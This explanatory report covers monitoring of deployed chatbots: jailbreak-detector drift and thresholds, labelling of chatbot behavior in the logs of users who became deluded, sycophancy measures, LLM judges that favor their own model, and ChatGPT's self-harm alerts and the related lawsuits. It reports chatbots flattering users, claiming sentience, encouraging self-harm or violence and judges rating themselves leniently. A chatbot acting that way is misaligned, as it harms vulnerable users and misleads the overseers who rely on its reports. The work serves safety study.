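The features that accompany the alarm also need careful interpretation. In the ICML paper, jailbreaks fall into two groups, direct prompts and prompts with elaborate scaffolding, which lie in nearly perpendicular directions in the model's internal states. This counts against the idea that a single direction governs whether a model refuses. But harmless prompts divide the same way, so a prompt's position along one of these directions is weak evidence of misuse. The features also have no names until someone reads the prompts behind them. A safety team could use the features to decide which prompts to read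 first, and perhaps to define a new named feature, but should not suspend accounts because of a batch alarm.

### Noticing a shift and resetting the threshold

A simpler alarm uses only a safety classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap, across all possible values, between the shares of the two sets that fall below the same value. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.5 but only 75% of the latest ones are, the gap at 0.5 is 20 percentage points.

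The method detected 86.8% of the shifts Leong constructed, after about 40 prompts on average with the smaller window. The shifts were large because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. With two sets of 100 scores, chance produces a gap of about 19 points in one comparison out of 20, so a rise in attacks from 0.1% to 1% of traffic would go unnoticed. The alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether the classifier has become less accurate.

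Leong keeps the reference fixed so that it can't drift with the traffic, but the reference has to represent normal use. On varied production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic.

The classifier's threshold needs the same attention. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate when harmless traffic changes. The GradSafe detector lacked this ability in tests by Sheta and colleagues, where a threshold that suited synthetic chats failed on real ones. The usual remedy is to collect recent harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only the permitted share of them exceeds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 10 of 10,000 prompts would score above the threshold, so a few jailbreaks mislabelled as harmless would distort it.

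Resetting a threshold can't make a weak detector better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five detectors, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, which brought false positive rates to 11–23% but reduced jailbreak detection from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors now caught only 10–14% of jailbreaks, roughly the rate at which they flagged harmless content.

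How well recalibration works depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that can decline to decide. In one test, precision fell to 0.753 when requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases.

The problem is harder when the inputs stay the same but the correct verdicts change. This can happen when a company revises its policy, as Anthropic did when it loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026. Piet and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a prompt's correct label never changes. Comparing old and new prompts can't reveal such a shift, so detecting it requires new labels, and small shifts require many. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3%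 of the time. After a 5% shift, new labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of cases that the system decided. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system decided no cases.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a repair that leaves the original classifier unchanged. A small added layer reads the classifier's internal states, estimates the probability that each verdict conflicts with the company's policy, and reverses verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Changes in these estimates also warn of distribution shift. After a warning, the team first updates the added layer with a limited number of new labels, and retrains the classifier only if that fails. The layer improved agreement with the policy in every test, across three classifiers and two datasets, and in the best case it caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had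 missed. An unchanged classifier is easier to compare from month to month, but an auditor checking a past verdict would also need the version of the added layer that was running that day, because the layer can reverse the classifier's verdict.

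## Labelling chatbot behavior in the logs of users who became deluded

The previous four cases concern people who try to misuse a chat system. A chatbot can also do harm when the user isn't trying to misuse it, and a monitor then has to examine what the chatbot writes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot messages in the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

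Some of the users answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by AI. Several believed they had made discoveries in physics or mathematics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Every log contains delusional content because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

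### A codebook drawn from the logs and from clinical scales

Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and three logs in full, and listed the patterns they noticed. The team, which included a psychiatrist, also drew on clinical rating scales for psychosis and the diagnostic criteria for psychotic disorders. Their first codebook had 53 codes. Over three rounds, they labelled messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and revised the definitions where the two sets of labels disagreed. The final codebook has 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's.

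The definitions are fairly strict. For example, a chatbot counts as claiming a unique connection with the user only if it compares itself with other people. "I'm the only one who gets you" qualifies, but "You're my everything" does not.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labelled the messages. For each code, it received the definition, some examples, the message to be labelled and the three messages before it. It had to explain its decision, quote the words that supported it, and give a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable). The cutoff for applying a label was 7 for most codes, but 9 for those about self-harm and violence and a few others, to reduce false labels. A score of 8 was therefore enough to label a message as showing romantic interest, but not as encouraging violence.

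The copied words make each label easy to check against the transcript, but Gemini received at most four messages at a time, so it could miss a delusion that took hundreds of messages to build up. Someone has to combine the labels to describe a whole conversation.

### Where people and the labeller disagree

To test the labels, Moore and colleagues chose 20 messages for each code, ten that the LLM had marked as matches and ten at random. Three of the researchers labelled each message without knowing the LLM's answer. Agreement (kappa) was 0.613 among the researchers and 0.566 between the LLM and the majority of the researchers. The comparison favors the LLM, because the majority label of three people is steadier than any one person's and so easier to match.

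The sample also contained a far higher share of matches than the logs do. On the 280 random messages alone, kappa fell to 0.555 among the people and 0.448 for the LLM. The LLM applied the code in question to 49 of these messages, and the human majority applied it to 25. Averaged over all codes, the LLM may therefore label the behaviors about twice as often as people would.

The average conceals large differences between codes. The last column of the table gives the mean of the users' individual rates.

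| What the chatbot does | Kappa among people | Kappa, LLM and people | LLM labels that people confirmed | Share of chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience or feelings | 0.79 | 0.89 | 13 of 14 | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 | 11 of 12 | 9.1% |
| Praises or encourages the user | 0.54 | 0.50 | 15 of 18 | 65.0% |
| Calls the user or their ideas hugely significant | 0.17 | 0.24 | 4 of 13 | 37.5% |
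| Restates what the user said | 0.74 | 0.36 | 3 of 9 | 36.3% |
| Expresses friendship | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1 of 6 | 10.8% |
| Encourages or assists violence | 0.88 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 0.1% |

With 20 messages per code, only the large differences mean much. People hardly agreed about friendship or huge significance, so those definitions need work before any labeller could apply them well. People agreed almost perfectly about encouraging violence, but the LLM was wrong in seven of its ten labels for that code, so a better model or prompt might fix the problem. For restating, Moore and colleagues suspect that the LLM may simply be more thorough than people.

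Two labels were practically untested because the sample contained no confirmed example of the chatbot dismissing counterevidence or telling users that other people admire them. The LLM still applied these two labels to more than 16,000 messages in the logs.

### Praise, claims of sentience and replies to violent thoughts

Moore and colleagues give two totals for sycophancy, more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Their table of results has no combined figure. The most common sycophancy label, praise or encouragement, applies to 65.0% of messages, so the total can't be lower than that if the labels are right. The figures for the other large components are less certain. If people would confirm only four in 13 of the labels for huge significance, its share would drop from 37.5% to about 12%. Another component, restating what someone has said, is also an ordinary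 way to check understanding. Whether it should count as sycophancy is a question of construct validity, like the one about psychologists' word counts.

A single log contains 31% of all the messages, and averaging over users keeps that one person from dominating the results. For the average user, the chatbot expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages. A few heavy users had many such exchanges, so counting every message equally would raise the share to about 23%, assuming the chatbot wrote about half of all messages.

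Sentience, at 21.2%, is the most dependable of the common labels, and 18 of the 19 logs contain at least five messages with that label. But besides outright claims to be conscious, the label covers expressions of feeling, such as the chatbot telling a user that it believed in them "with every ounce of my soul".

The researchers read every user message that the LLM had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones. They then examined the chatbot's behavior within the next three messages. After suicidal messages, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases according to the chart and the introduction, but 17% according to the main text. The chart gives 16.7% for discouraging violence, so the main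 text may have used that figure by mistake.

Either figure could be much too high, because the researchers did not check all the chatbot's replies by hand the way they checked the users' messages. If people confirmed only three in ten of the labels, as they did in the test, 33.3% would fall to about 10%. The percentages also describe very few people, since only two users sent more than four violent messages. Some of the failures are clear without statistics. For example, when a user threatened to kill employees of an AI company, the chatbot endorsed the idea of retribution.

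### From labelled messages to a measure of the conversation

The simplest measure of a conversation is the share of its messages that carry a label, but this doesn't reflect their order. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test with measures that do. In one part, a model has to defend a position while the user keeps disagreeing, and GPT-4o judges after each of five turns whether the model still holds it. Turn of Flip is the turn at which the model first gives up its position, and Number of Flip is how many times it changes sides.

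| The model's five replies | Share giving up the position | Turn of Flip | Number of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds, holds, holds, gives up, gives up | 40% | 4 | 1 |
| Gives up, holds, gives up, holds, holds | 40% | 1 | 3 |

The first model changed its position under pressure, and the second was inconsistent from the start. Some of the published scores are below 1, so they apparently count the turns in which the model kept its position, which would be three for the first model and none for the second. The models tested are now old, but their scores differed widely. In debates, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept its position for 0.83 turns on average and the 72-billion-parameter version for 4.90.

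GPT-4o agreed closely with people in the debates, with a kappa of 0.917. Kappa was 0.690 when a model had to object to a stereotype hidden in the user's question, and 0.631 when it had to correct a false assumption. A model may also give in because it lacks the knowledge to identify an assumption as false, which isn't sycophancy. When Hong and colleagues asked directly about assumptions that the models had not corrected, the models identified 51% to 75% of them as false, so a lack of knowledge could explain the rest.

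A measure based on the first flip is sensitive to labelling mistakes. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 10% of replies, independently. In a conversation where the model never gives in, the measured share of replies where it does will be about 10% instead of zero, which is tolerable. But the chance of at least one false flip is 41% over five replies (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% over 20. The maximum rule for forecasting hostile discussions has the same weakness. Counting a flip only when two replies in a row carry the label would reduce the chance over five replies from 41% to about 4%, but the monitor would detect a real flip one turn later.

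Order matters in practice too. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations with two versions of ChatGPT. In the ordinary chat interface, the versions based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and then less and less, whereas GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, an improvement that a company would have missed if it tracked only the overall rate.

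### Do these messages keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues also examined which labels go with long conversations, comparing messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest in a message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after messages that did not. When the chatbot implied it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

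This comparison shows that these labels are more common in long conversations, not that such messages prolong conversations. At equal relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. For example, a message halfway through a conversation of 100 messages has 50 after it, and one halfway through a conversation of 40 has 20. The labels could be more common in long conversations just because people who become attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

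After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot expressed it too within three messages were 7.4 times as high as they were overall, and the odds that it implied sentience were 3.9 times as high. As with the repetition that Akpinar and colleagues found, these ratios could be high just because romantic exchanges are concentrated in some users' logs.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence from an experiment. A language model played users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. LLM judges scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and the scores for concerning behavior rose as conversations went on. The researchers then went back to the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced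 it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation.

The effect is modest but showed no clear sign of fading, so catching the first alarming reply has some value. Rewriting the user's preceding message also made the chatbot's reply safer. A rising risk score may therefore reflect the user escalating as well as the chatbot getting worse, and a monitor that labels only the chatbot's messages can't distinguish the two.

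### Judges that go easy on themselves

LLM judges produced nearly all of these labels and scores, so their errors matter. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that rewording the scoring criteria hardly changed the results, and that the overall risk scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.91. They also had 27 doctors rate individual exchanges. The correlation between the judge's ratings and a doctor's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that their human graders agreed less with each other than with GPT-5.

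A judge can do better than a second doctor and still be far from perfect. If the doctors' errors are independent and equally large, a judge that measured exactly what the doctors have in common would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with any one of them. The LLM reached about three quarters of that. A judge that correlates well with doctors over thousands of replies can also be biased toward one chatbot.

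Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for such a bias by having four models score conversations in which those models had also been the chatbots. The judges gave lower risk scores to replies from their own model than other judges gave to the same replies. A comparison of Claude and GPT judges showed no general leniency toward other models from the same developer.

This affects the audit's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated safest of the nine chatbots, but it had also played the users and scored the individual turns. A different Claude model scored the conversations as a whole. When GPT-5 played the users and did the scoring instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behavior rose from 1.02 to 1.9. The next best chatbot scored 3.02, but that was in the original audit, so the two scores are not fully comparable. Moore and colleagues largely avoided the problem because they used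 a Google model to label logs that came mostly from OpenAI's models. A company that used its chatbot to monitor that same chatbot's replies would still have the problem.

*EUDAIMONIA* appears to give more reassuring evidence. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checked replies from 26 models, including its own, against nine rules. One rule forbids flattery, and another requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96).

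However, a judge could favor its own model and still produce a correlation that high. If it moved its own model up ten places out of 26 and kept the others in order, the correlation would be 0.96. The ranking would also stay the same if one judge found half as many violations as another in every model. The ranking may be enough for someone choosing between chatbots, but it doesn't tell a safety team how often its chatbot misbehaves.

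The researchers also checked whether models did well only because their developers had prepared for the test. They published the test's opening messages in May 2026 and kept a set of longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, had the lowest violation rates on both sets. Grok 4.7 had violations in 13.8% of checks on the opening messages and 20.1% on the longer conversations, and GPT-6 Astra had them in 19.2% and 24.0%. Other models ranked differently on the two sets, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which was fifth on the opening messages and 11th of 16 on the longer conversations. Testing only first replies can therefore be misleading.

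Results can depend more on what is tested than on which judge is used. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behavior from GPT-4o through the programming interface that researchers normally use as on ChatGPT's website. Through the same interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August 2025 and roughly the reverse in October, with GPT-5 as the grader both times. An outside auditor may therefore be testing something other than what users receive. A monitor that reads real conversations, as a company's own can, avoids this problem.

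### A trained detector of sycophancy

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, trained classifiers to label one kind of sycophancy. The training labels came from an experiment, so nobody had to judge what counts as flattery. They asked a model 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers agreed. In new conversations, the user then stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. They counted the reply as sycophantic if the model changed its verdict.

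The 17 models gave 290,460 labelled replies across 600 topics. They reversed themselves in 5% to 56% of cases, and the more capable models did so less often.

The classifiers received only the reply, not the question or the user's preference. The best of them, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, had an average AUROC of 0.701 across five model families, compared with 0.590 and 0.536 for two prompted LLMs. Those LLMs had only seven and eight billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a trained classifier would beat a current LLM judge. It also doesn't show how either would do if given the user's message, which Moore and colleagues' labeller had and which makes a chatbot's change of mind much easier to recognize.

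The classifiers performed worse on models they hadn't been trained on. A smaller RoBERTa trained on one model family had an average AUROC of 0.667 on that family and 0.595 on the others. Training on several families at once helped a great deal. In a separate set of tests, AUROC was 0.873 on a family of open-weight models left out of training, and 0.795 on OpenAI's models after training only on open-weight ones. A special training method contributed only one or two points of this improvement, and the rest came from pooling the data. A company could therefore probably classify a new chatbot's behavior reasonably well without labeled examples from it, provided the training data came from enough different models.

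The classifiers are opaque, so it is hard to tell what they detect. They may have learned which opinions models usually hold. Nearly every model presumably approves of cleaning up after pets, so a reply that disapproves is likely to be a reversal, whatever its tone. Jiang and colleagues kept the test topics out of the training data, but general knowledge of what people approve of would still carry over to those topics. A classifier that relied on this knowledge would do well in the experiment but be little help in a conversation about a user's new theory of physics.

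The classifiers also performed worst on the kind of model that a company with an up-to-date chatbot would need to monitor. They caught reversals more easily in models that reversed themselves more often, and did little better than guessing on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the study. Even a perfect detector of reversals would miss most of the behavior that the codebook covers, such as when a chatbot agrees with a delusion from the beginning and so never reverses its position.

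### How common the behavior is in ordinary traffic

None of these studies measures how often chatbots behave this way with ordinary users. Moore and colleagues studied people who had come to harm, and Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated vulnerable users. *EUDAIMONIA* filtered 1.4 million opening messages in English down to 1,047, or about 0.07%. The researchers designed the filters to find clear examples in casual conversation and don't know how many cases the filters discarded, so this percentage doesn't show how common the behavior is. The violation rates in the finished test are far higher than in normal use because the researchers selected or rewrote the messages to provoke violations.

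*Who's in Charge?* still provides the most useful estimate. It found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. This rate can't be compared with the 21.2% for claims of sentience, which is a share of messages rather than conversations and includes any expression of feeling, not only severe cases.

Nobody knows what share of the codebook's flags would be correct when harm is that rare, because Moore and colleagues had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Praise, summaries and friendly remarks are common in harmless chats too. The researchers say the codebook describes what happened to these users but can't tell delusional logs from others. They recommend using the labels to compute broad statistics or to select messages for people to review.

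A company could raise the base rate by monitoring only emotional conversations, which make up 2.9% of Claude's traffic according to an Anthropic estimate that Moore and colleagues cite. But this filter might have missed the conversations of several of the 19 users until the delusion was well established, because they began with career advice, a screenplay, physics, or ideas for inventions.

Measuring prevalence with an LLM judge also requires a correction for its errors. If the judge labels a share p of conversations, and its recall and false positive rate are r and q, the true share is

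(p − q)/(r − q).

Suppose a judge with 80% recall labels 5% of conversations. If its false positive rate is 4%, the true share is 1/76, or 1.3%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the true share is zero. To measure a behavior as rare as one in 1,300 conversations, researchers need to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which requires people to check a great many conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about eight severe cases. Researchers can get by with less checking if they review most of the conversations that the judge flags and a large random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their share of traffic.

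## ChatGPT's detection of suicide risk and its alerts to people

Moore and colleagues labelled their logs after the users had come to harm. A company that monitors live conversations can act sooner, but a flag helps someone in danger only if the chatbot responds differently or another person finds out. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for signs of suicide, self-harm and violence in ChatGPT conversations, and staff review what the monitors flag. In some cases OpenAI then alerts a parent, a contact the user has chosen, or the police.

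### From an automated flag to an alert

The detection tools OpenAI lists in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognizes copies of known files. Some are easy to interpret. For example, anyone with the blocklist can see which entry matched, but a classifier's flag may have no such explanation. OpenAI doesn't specify which tools it uses to detect which dangers.

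Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Users can appeal a ban.

| Who receives the alert | Which users it covers | Published trigger | What the recipient learns |
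|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Possible signs of acute distress | The general concern, without access to the conversation |
| Trusted contact | Adults who have named someone | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a link to advice |
| Police | Any user | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Not specified |

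OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how alerts work for adult users. When the automated monitor detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, and OpenAI sends the notice only if the reviewers share the concern. The company aims to finish this review in under an hour.

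The user therefore learns of the flag before anyone has confirmed it. They can then contact someone themselves, but a user who wants to avoid an alert learns what to leave out next time. Users can also remove their contact at any time.

OpenAI treats danger to oneself and danger to others differently. In August 2025, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. That October, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) said OpenAI could give emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager. The April 2026 description mentions the police only when discussing harm to others. If an adult at risk of suicide hasn't named a contact, ChatGPT may offer helpline numbers without anyone else learning of the danger.

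The order of the steps is public, but the thresholds and error rates are not. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic asked how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each case. Engadget also asked what kinds of conversation about eating disorders would trigger an alert. OpenAI answered only that any conversation suggesting possible "serious self-harm" could trigger one.

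### What ChatGPT carries over from earlier messages

Like the reviewers, ChatGPT considers more than one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training it to connect a request with warning signs earlier in the same conversation. To connect separate conversations, a model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. Suppose a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday asks how to find out when someone leaves work. Thursday's question would look ordinary without a note about Monday's conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

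In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe.

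The summaries are in plain language, so a person can compare each one with the conversation it describes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most summaries were slightly imprecise or, much more worryingly, that five in six were perfect and one in six scored 1.

These results all concern ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI doesn't say whether the summaries also feed the monitor that triggers alerts, or whether that monitor scores single messages or whole conversations. A lawsuit against the company shows why this matters.

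### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 allegedly scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although the company was able to and already did so when users asked for copyrighted text.

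The last image he uploaded, hours before his death, showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. The family attributes this score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that developers can use to score text and images. Their lawyers may therefore have calculated some of the scores afterwards. If so, those scores would not show what OpenAI's staff could have seen at the time.

If the figures are right, they show the weakness of scoring each message separately. A monitor that examined only the last image would have found nothing wrong, and 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. The number of flagged messages per week was a much clearer sign of risk. A rule that sent an account to a reviewer after ten flagged messages in a week would be completely readable, and it would have sent this account by April.

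One case can't show how many other accounts such a rule would select. People who are grieving, recovering from an earlier crisis or writing a novel might also get more than ten flags in a week. OpenAI would have to test the rule on ordinary traffic to find out whether its reviewers could handle the number of accounts it selects.

The family also argues that OpenAI tested its models the wrong way. They cite company results in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, passed 100% of single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% of tests with several turns. On the day the family first sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

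OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reported that OpenAI blamed "misuse" of the product.

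These arguments don't contradict the allegation about the flags, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times while nobody at OpenAI looked at the scores. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full conversations under seal, so outsiders can't settle the matter from the transcripts.

The claims about the 377 messages remain allegations, and the case is now part of a larger proceeding. An order of the Superior Court of California (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT product liability cases in a petition for coordination. OpenAI has confirmed that the court combined several of these cases and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability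 cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their suits in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

The Raine family alleges that flags led to no intervention. In a Canadian case, OpenAI banned the user, and the dispute is about whether it should also have told the police. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed and injured people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on April 29 (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not reporting it to the authorities.

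If this is correct, the monitor had detected the danger and given it a readable label. But a label of this kind identifies only the subject of the conversation. It doesn't show whether an attack is likely or how soon it might happen, which a reviewer has to judge before calling the police. Banning the account doesn't make the person any less dangerous to others, and the company can no longer follow what they write there.

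OpenAI's published criteria for telling the police changed between August 2025 and April 2026. Under the earlier version, reviewers could refer cases that involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In the later version, published the day before the families sued, OpenAI commits to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI says the criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The announcement doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, so it is unclear whether the shooting prompted this wording.

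Flexible criteria probably catch more real threats, but they are harder to audit. If the rule required a named target and a date, an outsider with the transcript could check whether OpenAI had followed it. When the rule depends on judgment, two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions and both follow the policy. Referring every flag to the police would be consistent, but flags for rare events are often wrong, and a police visit to someone who was writing fiction can itself cause harm.

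A flag may also matter in court. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for a company to argue that it could not have known when its own monitor has labelled an account as planning violence. This could give companies a legal incentive to keep less informative records, although safety teams and auditors would want more detail.

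### Two alerts in 450 prompts

The evidence from lawsuits comes from cases that ended badly. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts directly by writing messages from accounts it had registered as teenagers'. It ran tests before and after August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes three relevant tests, all with the teenager's account linked to a parent's.

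| Test | Accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | One, registered to a 13-year-old | 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| After the launch | Another, also registered to a 13-year-old | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the subject |
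| New accounts | More than a dozen, with no earlier chats | Conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None |

The headline result comes from the second row, but two alerts for 251 prompts doesn't mean that the monitor's recall was under 1%. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number or a referral to a doctor. That is a lower bar than alerting a parent. The prompts also covered many conditions, while OpenAI's alerts cover only suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Alerts about eating disorders only became available on September 10, about two weeks into the testing. One alert can also reasonably cover many messages on the same subject.

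The new accounts are stronger evidence. Testers posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. Each conversation contained explicit statements about the crisis, starting within the first few exchanges. According to OpenAI's description, such conversations should at least have been candidates for an alert. In one exchange, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though the alerts were turned on.

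OpenAI disputes the findings. It argues that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, as Tech Times UK reported in *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It also explained that linking a parent's account can take several hours because it first checks that the adult is the parent. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media learned of the linking delay, about three hours, when OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment. It then found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions.

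The objection matters because the organization doesn't give the number in each group. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, an OpenAI system that alerted parents in 39% of such conversations would still miss all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The result would then rule out a system that reliably alerts parents, but not one that alerts them a third of the time.

Common Sense Media says that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. This is possible, but the test can't distinguish this from other explanations. The accounts that received alerts had sent hundreds of prompts, so they had many more chances to trigger one even if the monitor didn't use history. The two alerts that followed the launch also came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. One of the notices referred to "a prompt" from the child, which is weak evidence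 that a single message had triggered it.

Alerts seem to have become faster. Engadget reported that they took at least 24 hours in a Common Sense Media test in November 2025. The two alerts after the launch met OpenAI's one-hour target. Common Sense Media found that with some AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes of the first explicit message.

The alert system does not cover teenagers who registered as adults or who unlink their accounts, which they can do at any time. OpenAI uses a model to estimate users' ages, but in a test of about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, none of the accounts was moved into the teen version. In some of those prompts, the tester claimed to be 13.

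### Why outsiders can't tell which part failed

A missing alert could result from a failure at any of several points. The accounts may not have finished linking. The automated monitor may have missed the conversation, or given it a score below the threshold for review. A reviewer may have read the conversation and dismissed it, or a backlog may have delayed the review. The notice may have been sent but not reached the parent.

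Suppose that 100 conversations warrant an alert but parents receive only 10. The monitor may have flagged 90 of the conversations and the reviewers approved 10, or the monitor may have flagged only 10 and the reviewers approved them all. In the first case, the company needs to retrain its reviewers or change their instructions, while in the second it needs a better monitor. A tester who sees only the teenager's messages and the parent's inbox can't tell which case applies.

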